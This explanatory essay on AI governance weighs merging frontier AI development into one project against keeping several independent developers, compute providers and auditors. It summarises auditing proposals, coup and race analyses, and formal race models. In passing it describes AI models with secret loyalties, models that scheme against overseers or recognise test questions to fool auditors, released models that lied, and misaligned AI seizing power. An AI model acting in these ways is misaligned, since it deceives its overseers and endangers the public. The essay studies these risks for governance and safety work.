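# Keeping several independent developers, compute providers and auditors in control of frontier AI

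## Who holds the capacity to build and test frontier AI

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and those close behind them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, count a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. A few companies build such systems, a few suppliers provide the chips and data centres, and a few small outside organisations test the systems. People who work on AI governance disagree about whether that is too few or too many. Some would merge frontier development into a single project that a government could supervise closely. Others want several organisations to stay independent, so that nobody escapes every check. But formal independence does little if the organisations cannot do the work, which differs considerably between developers, compute providers and auditors.

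A developer trains frontier AI systems. A compute provider owns or supplies the chips and data centres that developers use. The term "compute" covers these and the electricity that powers them. An auditor is an outside organisation that uses non-public information to check a developer's safety claims, systems and practices. Most outside checking today is narrower than an audit. Evaluators test particular models, for example to find out how much a model would help someone planning a cyberattack, and such tests may form one part of an audit.

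In late 2026 the leading developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose AI laboratory is Google DeepMind. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also compete in the United States, as do DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu in China. Nvidia designs the chips that most of them use, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave rent out data centres, so Google is both a developer and a compute provider. The best-known outside testers are METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley; Apollo Research in London; and the British government's AI Security Institute.

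### What training, running and testing require

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) names training data, computation and improved algorithms as three ingredients of better models. Training has two main stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict enormous quantities of text. In reinforcement learning, it then practises tasks such as writing code or solving scientific problems, and the training process strengthens behaviour that scores well. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Besides the final training run, a developer pays for staff, data and many unsuccessful experiments.

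Producing one answer takes far less computing than training the model, but every user adds to the load, and so does every agent (a model that carries out a long task by itself). Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) describes more than 30,000 research and engineering agents working at the same time on Anthropic's internal platform. Even a developer with no paying customers would need a large number of chips to keep up.

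Testing takes less computing than building. In the company statement that Infobae summarises, Anthropic said that safety research usually needs less computing than large training runs, and that in one week of July 2026 safety work took 6% of the computing it spent on AI research and development. That is one company's figure for one week, and it covers more than testing, so it gives only a rough idea of what an outside auditor would need. Access and expertise are scarcer than computing. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to interview staff and to see model internals, training processes, governance records and how a company allocates its compute. They also want auditors to have expertise in security and governance as well as in AI evaluation. An auditor can hire experts, but it can get this access only if the developer grants it or a law requires it.

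### Real capacity

An organisation has real capacity when it has the resources, skill, access and freedom to do its job without permission from the actor it checks. Lacking any one of these makes it ineffective, and the lack of each has caused a well-known failure.

Universities lack the resources to train frontier models. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist and entrepreneur Andy Konwinski puts the full cost of training a new one in the billions of dollars and describes a "permissioned frontier" that researchers can reach only by joining one of a handful of private companies. In a June 2017 note reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever explained that academic laboratories could once compete with Google because a large cluster of machines let a company run more experiments,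 but not bigger ones. That changed when engineers learned to use hundreds of chips in a single experiment, which made the smallest competitive cluster 10 to 100 times larger.

Regulators have public money and legal powers but mostly lack technical skill. Segal observes in *The AI Balance of Power* that the leading laboratories understand their technology better than regulators do, which may leave governments unprepared for a sudden advance or unaware of a weakness. Some governments have more expertise than others, and Britain's institute employs its own specialists. An agency needs such staff to interpret the documents it has the power to demand.

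Brundage and colleagues found that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. Assessors with only this access can query a released model to learn how it behaves, but they can't learn how the developer ran its own tests or whether the developer softened or withheld a bad result. They also can't examine the stronger models that companies keep for internal use.

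Freedom to act is harder to judge from outside, as METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 shows. Anthropic invited METR to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviewed researchers, and that the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had complete independence in reaching its conclusions. Anthropic then redacted a good deal of the published report. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the missing passages were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster. In a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR noted that the redactions covered some of the findings that had most informed its conclusions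 about risk. Anthropic's reasons may well be good. But by the standard above, METR had the skill and unusually deep access but only part of the freedom, because it was there by invitation and the company under examination decided what everyone else could read.

Developers can lack freedom too, usually because they depend on suppliers. In September 2016 Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million worth of computing for $10 million, on terms that included promoting Microsoft's cloud service. Musk, then OpenAI's main backer, objected to the promotion and preferred to have no contract, accepting that Microsoft could then "turn us off at any time". The revised terms dropped the promotion and let either side end the deal at any time, which left OpenAI still dependent on Microsoft for computing.

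### How a second actor can check a first

A second organisation with real capacity can check the first in three ways, each of which a merger would weaken or remove. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024) describes these losses, where AGI means artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most intellectual work. A merger would leave fewer actors with the expertise and incentive to expose malpractice, end the competition to sell AI services to everyone else, and reduce the number of independent centres of power.

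Detecting wrongdoing is mainly the auditor's task. Forethought worries about "secret loyalties", in which someone trains a model to serve one person or faction while it appears to serve its users. Finding one would take people who know how to look and who do not answer to the culprit. Rival developers have the skill and a strong motive, but they usually see only the finished product. Compute providers can see how much computing a customer uses and when, but they can infer little from this about what it is for.

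Customers and governments that dislike one developer's terms can turn to another if its models are close enough in capability, and a developer with two compute suppliers has less to fear from either. Having a choice of auditors can be harmful, however, because the company being audited makes the choice. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.

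The remaining check, resisting coercion, matters for all three roles. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out in late 2025 and early 2026 over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Segal reads this as an apparent attempt to punish Anthropic and intimidate other firms, and points out that the US military was using Claude in its operations in Iran at the time. When there are several developers, a government can't control them all by punishing one, but it can take its business to whichever is most willing, so a refusal achieves little unless others refuse too. In a single project that works closely with the state, there might be nobody able to refuse. Auditors more often face pressure from the developer, which can end a contract with one critic more easily than it can silence several, provided they don't all depend on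 its fees.

### What several developers cost

Centralisation means merging frontier development into one project, public or private. Much of the case for it comes from race dynamics, the pressure on each developer to move faster or spend less on safety because a rival might get ahead. Miles Brundage, the lead author of the auditing proposal, warned in a paper for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that rapid competition was driving companies to cut corners. Forethought accepts that this pressure exists but adds that rivalry can also encourage safety, since companies scrutinise each other's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible.

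A common rule that limits speed or risk for every developer at once would relieve the pressure without a merger, but it is hard to agree on what to limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, recently proposed an industry-wide cap based on pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text (lower is better). Kaplan replied that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pre-training loss. His example was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss than the company's o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also scored lower on Anthropic's index of capability (137 against 149). The cap would therefore have applied to GPT-4.5 before it applied to o3, the more capable model.

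Correlated failure occurs when several actors make the same mistake at the same time for the same reason. If three auditors use the same test questions, a model that has learned to recognise those questions can fool all three. The second and third auditors then add cost and reassurance but hardly any protection.

### Two counterweights, two more competitors

The belief that AI is safer with several capable developers is older than most frontier AI companies, and it helped to create two of them. In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind the year before. Altman, Musk, Sutskever, Greg Brockman and others launched OpenAI as a nonprofit that December. A few months later Brockman explained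 the theory behind it to a magazine's fact-checker, saying that many agents with roughly equal capabilities "could keep any one bad actor in check".

In January 2016, a correspondent whose name is redacted in the archive had already warned Musk that open-sourcing AI might increase the danger. Sutskever largely agreed. He wrote that if OpenAI published everything, an unscrupulous person with an overwhelming amount of hardware could build an unsafe system, so the organisation should become less open as it got closer to its goal.

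The price of compute changed the project. OpenAI (2024) recalls that in early 2017 its founders realised they would need billions of dollars a year. By July Sutskever was writing that OpenAI had to have the best results in the field every year and "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". The founders then fell out over who would control it. In September Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They said they shared his fear of one under Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, but that the structure under discussion would let Musk become a dictator himself. Musk ended the talks nine minutes later. He left in February 2018, saying that Google needed a relevant competitor and that he would build it within Tesla, his car company. He later founded xAI and sued OpenAI, but a California jury rejected his claims in May 2026 (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules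 against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

These emails became public through that lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it, so each side had reason to release the ones that helped its case. But the founders wrote them years before the lawsuit, and the fear of a single controller appears throughout them, starting with the first message.

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and by September 2023 it had raised billions from Google, Amazon and others, according to Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023). A later Fortune profile attributes their departure partly to a concern that OpenAI was putting commercial products ahead of safety. Personal disputes probably contributed too, since a timeline in The Decoder lists conflicts over influence, recognition and trust going back to 2016.

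Anthropic argued in 2023 that it had reason to build frontier models because serious safety research needs an institution that has them. Some dangers, it said, appear only in very capable systems, and some safety methods work only on large models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) adds that Anthropic can also influence other companies through what he calls the race to the top. When job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he tells them to say so to the companies they turned down, and those companies then take an interest in the practice. He concedes that this works best when Anthropic is in the lead, and that being in the lead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz is more critical in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He concludes that Anthropic leads its rivals into both the race to the top and the race to advance AI, and he thinks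 this is a bad trade-off because even Anthropic's own standards are far too low.

In September 2026, Amodei conceded in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the field was moving too fast. He called for the whole industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities and promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with much the same access as an employee. Eight weeks later, METR published its estimate that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as it had a year before.

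## The arguments for one project and for several

Merging the American developers would end the race among them. In a Forethought analysis published in December 2024 and updated the following March, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar examine whether a single Western project would make the world safer. By centralising they mean merging all the projects or closing all but the leader, so that only one organisation does pre-training. They treat "Western" as more or less American, since they expect no serious contender outside the United States and China. They consider racing, the concentration of power, and information security, which here mostly means preventing model theft.

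### Racing

Davidson and Hadshar think racing does the most harm in the period between AI that matches human abilities and AI that far exceeds them (superintelligence). AI first threatens humanity as a whole in this period, and a pause for safety work would be most valuable then, but a developer with a rival close behind can't easily pause. A merger would remove the rival, but Davidson and Hadshar expect the gain to be smaller than it looks, because teams inside one project may race each other and because the government could regulate several companies instead of merging them. A merged project should therefore be compared with well-regulated companies that also compete to look responsible.

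They admit that good regulation is hard in a field this young and may not come at all. One reader of Forethought's paper added that rules strict enough to work would amount to centralisation anyway, since a single authority would decide who may train which model, when and by what methods. Davidson answered that he uses "centralisation" only for a single project doing pre-training, because his concern is sole control of the technology. The disagreement is partly about words, but a strict common rule does share one weakness with a merger, since everyone depends on the judgment of one authority.

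Pooling the country's chips in one project could ease the race with China or intensify it. It might extend the United States' lead, and the further ahead the country is, the less it needs to hurry. That works only if China doesn't respond. China might centralise too, perhaps more efficiently, or try to slow America down, for instance by blockading Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the advanced chips. The American project might also lose time to bureaucracy and produce fewer new ideas. And if politicians justify the merger as a way to beat China, they will find it harder to stop at the crucial moment, however large the lead.

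Several readers thought that a merger would greatly slow progress. One cited nuclear fusion, where many small projects in the 1960s gave way to a few giant machines and, in this reader's account, progress nearly stopped. Another replied that fusion had to wait for better magnets and electronics in any case. The example is inconclusive, and it is also unclear whether a slowdown would count for or against a merger, since people who want to beat China would object to it and people who want more time for safety research would welcome it. Forethought replied that the second view was reasonable but that it preferred careful prioritising to a general loss of competence.

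### Concentrated power and AI-enabled coups

Besides losing its competitors, a single project would probably grow closer to the government. The US government will work with frontier developers however many there are, but the president and other officials have limited time and can involve themselves much more deeply in one project than in five. The project would also gain access to the state's other resources, and Davidson and Hadshar expect the project and the government to become less independent of each other.

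Those who argue for several projects see a coup as the gravest danger of having only one. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts from the fact that seizing a country has always taken many people. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep the state running, and either group can refuse. If AI systems could do that work, a small group would no longer need to persuade the soldiers and officials.

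The group would first need better AI than anyone who might resist. When several developers are at about the same level, a plotter inside one of them faces opponents with comparable systems. Competition also pushes each company to sell its best model, which gives the rest of the government and the public access to it, while a monopolist faces no such pressure. One reader objected that a single project would still want the revenue and could charge very high prices. Forethought replied that the project could sell weaker models at a large mark-up and keep the strongest ones to entrench its position.

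The AI must also obey the plotters. The head of a project might openly order systems to follow his or her instructions above all others, but staff would notice. A model with a secret loyalty is harder to counter because it behaves normally while ministries and armed forces come to depend on it. If they rely on one supplier, a corrupted model may be in every AI system they use, whereas buying from several developers would limit it to some of them.

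The plotters then have to avoid discovery until it is too late to stop them. Rival developers employ many of the people who could expose a hidden loyalty. If the developers merged, these experts would either work for the single project or lose touch with the frontier, and anyone outside it would have no comparable AI system to help them search.

Competition is not a complete defence against secret loyalties. Davidson and Hadshar point out that a chief executive in a fierce race can more easily justify skipping the checks that would catch one. With more developers, more executives also have the opportunity to install one.

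In a forum discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter linked coups to the fear of AI takeover. Plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power and could not easily have people supervise it at the same time. If the AI were misaligned, meaning its goals differed from those its developers intended, it could seize power for itself. Measures against human coups would therefore also give some protection against AI takeover.

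A carefully designed single project could reduce these dangers. The government could let many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, require the project to disclose its capabilities and risk analyses, and forbid it to lobby politicians or invest in the media. Davidson and Hadshar doubt that such limits would last, because a monopoly can drop a rule as soon as policy changes, whereas a company that stops selling good products loses customers to its rivals. They say they have not seen a convincing plan for stopping a project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had huge amounts of power.

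### More places to steal from

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model without paying to develop it. A single project has fewer security systems that can fail, and it would probably have the government's best protection. But it might provoke earlier and more serious attacks, because China would take a merger as a sign that the United States considers AGI decisive. A large enough project might even be easier to infiltrate. In a reply to a reader, Forethought gave the example of a national project with 1,000 employees replacing three laboratories with 100 each.

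Critics answered that a group of developers is only as secure as its weakest member. One critic illustrated this with numbers they admitted were invented. In the example, hackers have a 50% chance of stealing from a central project. If they have to divide their effort among three companies, their chance against each might fall to 33%, but their chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.67^3, or about 70%. This assumes that the three companies' models are almost equally good, which makes all three worth stealing from. Anyone who wants the companies to balance each other's power has to make the same assumption.

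Forethought responded that security needs to be good enough, and that several companies might achieve this even if one project would be more secure. It guessed that the US government could bring between two and five projects up to the fourth or perhaps the fifth of the five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. The fifth is meant to withstand the most capable states. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wrote that no company met even the third level, at which a developer could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, though that assessment dates from 2024.

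Another reader thought the paper made the wrong comparison, because a model of a given capability should be equally tempting to steal whoever owns it, so better protection should mean fewer thefts. Forethought disagreed, arguing that the government's decision to centralise would itself convince China that AGI was worth stealing. Forethought still accepts that one project would keep out most thieves more reliably than several, with the likely exception of China, the most capable and motivated of them. This is a good argument for merging for anyone who worries mainly about terrorists or small states obtaining dangerous models.

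### More chances of disaster

Forethought's most persistent critic compared AGI development to drawing balls from an urn, some aligned and some misaligned. Each project means at least one more draw. The critic argued that a misaligned system does more harm than an aligned one can repair, because attacking is easier than defending. People are easy to kill, and credible threats against a few might be enough to gain control of a country. If one developer builds an aligned system three months before another builds a misaligned one, the head start may not help much.

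Racing makes this worse by lowering the proportion of good balls, but the argument doesn't depend on racing, since careful developers who ignore each other still make separate draws. The critic wanted as few draws as possible, with a close inspection and a long wait after each. During the wait, researchers would use any aligned AI to improve the odds of the next draw.

A single project is also easier to stop because fewer people need convincing. If its researchers see signs of scheming, in which a model conceals its aims from its overseers, they can investigate without losing ground to a domestic competitor. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no side on centralisation but calls this a key advantage of a government project. Such a project could set one set of thresholds for pausing, while competing companies tend to weaken theirs when a less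 careful rival gets ahead. If four of five developers pause, the fifth can still carry on. A regulator with power over all five could stop them together, but it would need technical staff who could recognise the danger and the authority to act quickly.

Hadshar replied that more projects also mean more attempts at alignment. Davidson said he would rather have five projects of which two had solved alignment than a single project with a two-in-five chance of solving it. He also argued that one responsible laboratory could change everyone's behaviour. It might find a solution to alignment and share it, produce convincing experimental evidence that ordinary training leads to power-seeking AI, or show that safe practices can be commercially viable. The critic estimated that these achievements, if they happened, would have a 75%, 30% and 20% chance respectively of meaningfully changing the risk,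 but doubted that companies would give valuable secrets to competitors.

Davidson and the critic later came somewhat closer to agreement. The critic had seen several companies release models that blatantly lied, and customers, including the critic, keep using them because they were more capable. Davidson apparently agreed that this was slight evidence against relying on consumers. He had also said that one good laboratory would outweigh one bad one for the next few years, but that this could easily reverse once superhuman AI could design world-ending weapons. AI has advanced a long way since that exchange, so his claim about the next few years is less reassuring now.

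Some arithmetic helps explain why both sides find their case obvious. Suppose that five independent developers each have a 5% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is then 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. Now suppose that five independent observers each have a 40% chance of exposing a concealed abuse. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6^5, or about 92%.

| Number of independent actors | Chance of at least one disaster (5% each) | Chance that someone exposes an abuse (40% each) |
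|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 40% |
| 2 | 10% | 64% |
| 3 | 14% | 78% |
| 5 | 23% | 92% |

Both columns assume that each actor succeeds or fails independently. If the actors always succeeded or failed together, the joint figures would fall to 5% and 40%. The example also keeps each developer's risk at 5%, although competition may raise it, as mathematical models of racing are meant to show.

The second observer adds 24 percentage points to the chance of exposure, and the fifth adds only 5. Each extra developer adds between 4 and 5 points to the chance of disaster, so the added benefit shrinks much faster than the added risk. The two columns measure different kinds of harm, so one should not be subtracted from the other. Observers also don't have to be developers. Auditors and evaluators with real capacity could provide much of the exposure without adding to the number of systems that might go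 wrong. The case for keeping several developers is stronger as long as outside testers lack that capacity and rival laboratories have much of the necessary skill.

### A tentative verdict

Davidson and Hadshar guess that centralising is probably net bad because it would concentrate power, though they call the overall effect "very unclear". Their conclusion depends a lot on how they rank the dangers. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many others in the field do, and they have not modelled the trade-off between that risk and the risk of dictatorship. A reader pointed out that it matters which people control the most powerful AI only if people control it at all, so someone who put the risk of misalignment much higher could accept every step of their argument and still prefer one project.

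They argue that a merger is not inevitable. Rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but if AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, a second project can be profitable even after splitting the revenue. They also don't think a leader will inevitably get too far ahead for rivals to catch up. A government could limit its lead by making it sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one.

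They also expect the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement to be larger than the difference between one project and several. Some readers worried less about having a single project than about who would run it, and one expected the president to appoint somebody who neither understood nor cared about the dangers. In a later comment, one of the authors, apparently Davidson, said he had become more worried about racing. He still thought that two projects were probably better than one, but also that two were better than six.

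### Designs between one and several

Most concrete proposals would merge some functions and keep others separate. Belfield favours a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading Western companies, loosely modelled on the F-35 fighter programme, in which allied countries take part in tiers according to what they contribute. Belfield ranks this allied project against private and purely national ones on seven properties. It comes first for legitimacy, safety, avoiding harmful races, keeping the peace and resisting misuse, second to a national project for security, and last for feasibility. These rankings are one author's judgments in an open debate, and the low rank for feasibility could outweigh all the others. Several governments would share the decisions, and companies would be partners, but the fourth of the plan's five phases merges the remaining projects into the allied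 one. That would leave several overseers and no independent Western developer.

Belfield excludes China because AI has too much military value and the risk of espionage is too high. But a reply under Forethought's paper pointed out that, in principle, the case for joining the American and Chinese efforts is stronger than the case for merging American companies, because Washington can regulate racing at home but nobody can regulate it between the two countries. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers a global project as one condition for relaxing a treaty that restricts AI development. Developers who say they want to spend more on safety could do so without being overtaken, and everyone outside the project would remain under the original restrictions. However, setting it up might take unprecedented coordination, and the project could become powerful relative to any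 single signatory. Many governments would supervise this single developer if they kept their word, but another of Forethought's readers expected spies to carry its discoveries to secret national projects, which governments might support more wholeheartedly than the shared one.

The most detailed design is in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), where the philosopher William MacAskill models the project on Intelsat, the international organisation founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making chips. Members would ban frontier training outside the project. The United States would have 52% of the votes, so it could take most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as what values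 to train into the AI, whether to release its weights and how to deploy it, would need a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

In addition to votes, MacAskill proposes placing half of the data centres outside the United States and giving the leaders of every founding country access to switches that could shut down all of them. If the technology allows, each founder would also hold one part of the encrypted weights, and decrypting them would require the consent of two-thirds of the founders. These measures are meant to stop the United States from taking over once AGI exists, but they might fail, since the United States would host the other half of the data centres and could try to disable the switches first. Compute and veto power would still be spread among several countries, but a single company might do all the development, because the project would contract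 it out to "one or more" companies. MacAskill tentatively considers such a project the best feasible option but worries that it would bring more bureaucracy, worse decisions and more concentrated power than well-regulated private development.

Davidson and Hadshar suggest a narrower monopoly, in which one project would do only pre-training and safety testing and would have to give private companies access to models close to its best. A comment under the paper describes a version with more than five such companies, which would adapt the models, build products and compete for customers. The central project could not charge the public monopoly prices or spend its profits on lobbying. Customers could still choose between suppliers, and many engineers outside the project would know its models well enough to notice if something was wrong.

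The division may be harder to maintain now than it seemed in 2024. Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable after pre-training, as Kaplan argued against OpenAI's proposed cap, so the companies downstream might resume the race at that stage. If the central project did that work itself, it would have the strongest systems for its own use. The comment concedes that limiting the project's power needs more study. Davidson and Hadshar also mention the reverse arrangement, in which several developers and their staff stay independent but need a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable model.

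Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, has proposed a network of public non-profit laboratories. A commenter on Forethought's paper describes the idea as a single coalition developing several AGIs together, with simultaneous training runs on separate clusters. This keeps more than one developer and more than one source of compute, while the shared schedule removes most of the reason to race. It does not reduce the number of chances for something to go wrong or the number of places to steal from, so its safety would depend on how well the laboratories shared their methods and protected their models.

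A government that creates a single project can still give several parties the power to halt or block its work. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, any member of the technical staff who suspected an imminent danger could halt a training run through one designated colleague, who would have no contact with the model in case it learned to manipulate people. A longer pause would need approval from increasingly senior officials. The president could also order a halt. A board of technical experts, with authority from Congress, would have to agree by a supermajority before the project began pre-training, moved on to further training, used a new model internally or gave it access to more systems.

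Internal auditors and a risk-monitoring team would work separately from the people managing the risks, and several safety teams would pursue different methods, because nobody knows which will succeed. Employees could also take a technical objection to an independent panel, as staff at America's Nuclear Regulatory Commission can, and remain anonymous while someone else argued their case. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that saboteurs could abuse the power to halt training, but thinks requiring senior approval for longer pauses would limit the damage. These measures would give a single project several internal critics, but they would all still belong to an organisation controlled by one government, and an employee who lost an appeal could not take their expertise to a rival laboratory.

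## Mathematical models of how the number of developers affects safety

The arithmetic in the last section assumed that each developer's chance of disaster was 5% however many rivals it had. Researchers who model technology races drop that assumption. They let each developer choose how carefully or how fast to work, and look for an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no developer can gain by changing only its own. In most of their models, having fewer developers is safer, but the reasons differ, and in some, adding a rival doesn't always increase the danger.

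### Skill, enmity and information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

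A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum μ determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is large, teams usually differ in ability by more than a team could gain by dropping its precautions. When μ is close to zero, skill matters little and every team drops all its precautions.

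In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose all n teams have chosen the same safety level s, and one considers lowering its own by a tiny amount ε. This raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to the team than a rival's win, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and its AI would now be more dangerous by ε, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en). If that figure exceeds 1, the teams choose complete safety. Below that limit, doubling the number of teams halves the safety level, because lowering s still improves a team's chances by the same amount, but the team is less likely to be the winner, and only the winner's safety level matters.

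Better information usually makes this worse. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak and can afford to be careful if it is strong. When everyone knows everything, the leader only has to worry about the runner-up, and its safety level is its lead divided by e. The average lead is μ/(n + 1), so it shrinks as teams join, and a leader with a close rival takes few precautions. Setting μ = 2 and e = 1 in the formulas gives these chances of disaster:

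| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this model, having information about capabilities never makes teams safer than having none. Teams that know every team's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own when skill and enmity both matter little. Extra teams usually raise the risk, but they lower it when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. With enmity e = 0.5 and the importance of skill μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats four others.

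Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust between teams and, in most situations, merging them. But their model leaves out one of the dangers in the urn argument, that each additional team brings another chance of an accident. Only the winner's safety level counts in the model, so a fifth team adds risk only by putting pressure on the others. The risk of separate accidents would be additional.

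### Why two developers may be the worst number

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a contest in which each player chooses how loosely to restrain a technology. Looser restraints make the technology stronger, but if any player crosses an unknown threshold, everyone is destroyed. The least careful player therefore sets the risk for all. Anyone more careful than that gives up a chance of winning without making the world safer, so in equilibrium all players choose the same level of restraint. The player keenest to win determines which levels can be sustained.

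A sole developer would be safer than two competing developers. Beyond two, though, extra competitors make everyone more careful, because a small improvement is less likely to decide the contest, while being destroyed is about as bad as before. If N developers are equally matched, slightly loosening the restraints raises a developer's chance of winning by an amount proportional to (N − 1)/N², which is 1/4 for two developers, 2/9 for three and 4/25 for five.

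Adding players reduces the risk only modestly in Polborn's numerical example, where a catastrophe does ten times as much harm as the prize is worth. If a player whose technology is 10% stronger than a rival's has about 1.3 times the rival's odds of winning, the chance of catastrophe is 6.7% with two players, 6.1% with three and 4.5% with five. If the same advantage multiplies the odds by about 17, the figures rise to 42%, 39% and 32%. The value of a small lead therefore matters far more in this example than the number of players. These figures are also for the best equilibria. Complete recklessness is always an equilibrium too, because a player gains nothing by being careful if everyone else has abandoned all restraint.

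### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

Polborn also co-wrote *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), which reaches the more familiar conclusion that splitting the industry among more firms brings AGI sooner and makes it more dangerous. In its model, the industry has a fixed pool of resources. Each firm divides its share between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI proves catastrophic. When more firms share the pool, more of it goes on speed, because separate companies each want to be first, whereas divisions of a single company with the same total resources would gain nothing from overtaking each other.

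Each firm can expect to benefit from reaching AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical size. Above that size, the expected value of reaching it is negative, but firms race anyway. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, Dziuda explains that a firm that drops out still suffers if another firm causes a catastrophe, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has the bleaker result that players deploy early no matter how large the catastrophe would be, because they would all share it.

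The critical size also determines how limits on developers' compute affect safety. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer if the industry is below the critical size, because firms spend some of the extra on safety, but more dangerous if the industry is above it. A cap on chips could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with few developers. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and progress.

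Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can improve welfare in some environments, and so can the entry of a cautious public developer. Such a developer would offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more careful. Although the model generally favours fewer firms, an additional competitor can therefore make the race safer if it is careful enough.

### The racing hurdle

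Gan (2026, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*) tries to measure how much faster developers advance AI when they compete than they would under a common rule. The model covers a takeoff period, which begins with an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its compute to spend on making models more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers. If misalignment or loss of control causes a catastrophe at any developer, all of them lose everything.

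Slowing down has a benefit and a cost. Safety research carries on in the meantime, so developers know more when they reach each new level of capability, but they also spend longer exposed to the dangerous models they already have. Gan calls the net reduction in hazard from one more month of delay the value of a month, V. (Hazard here is a running total of danger. A total of H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − exp(−H), so small amounts are close to percentage points.) If safety research taught nobody anything, V would be negative and even a common rule would not slow development. In the main scenario V is positive and rises with speed. Developers keep accelerating until V reaches their hurdle, the smallest reduction in hazard for which they would accept another month's delay. A high hurdle therefore means a fast race. For N competing developers it is

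V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

The monthly discount rate r is the proportion of its value that a payoff loses with each month of waiting, and Gan sets it at 0.25%. Each of the N developers has a business worth B, and one of them will also win a prize Π for commercial leadership. The prize's share of everything the industry has at stake is π = Π/(Π + NB), which is one half with three developers and a prize worth three times B. The contest sensitivity κ measures how much finishing early helps a developer win the prize. Gan sets it at 0.075, so each month of head start improves a developer's odds against a given rival by about 8%, and a year's head start multiplies them by 2.5.

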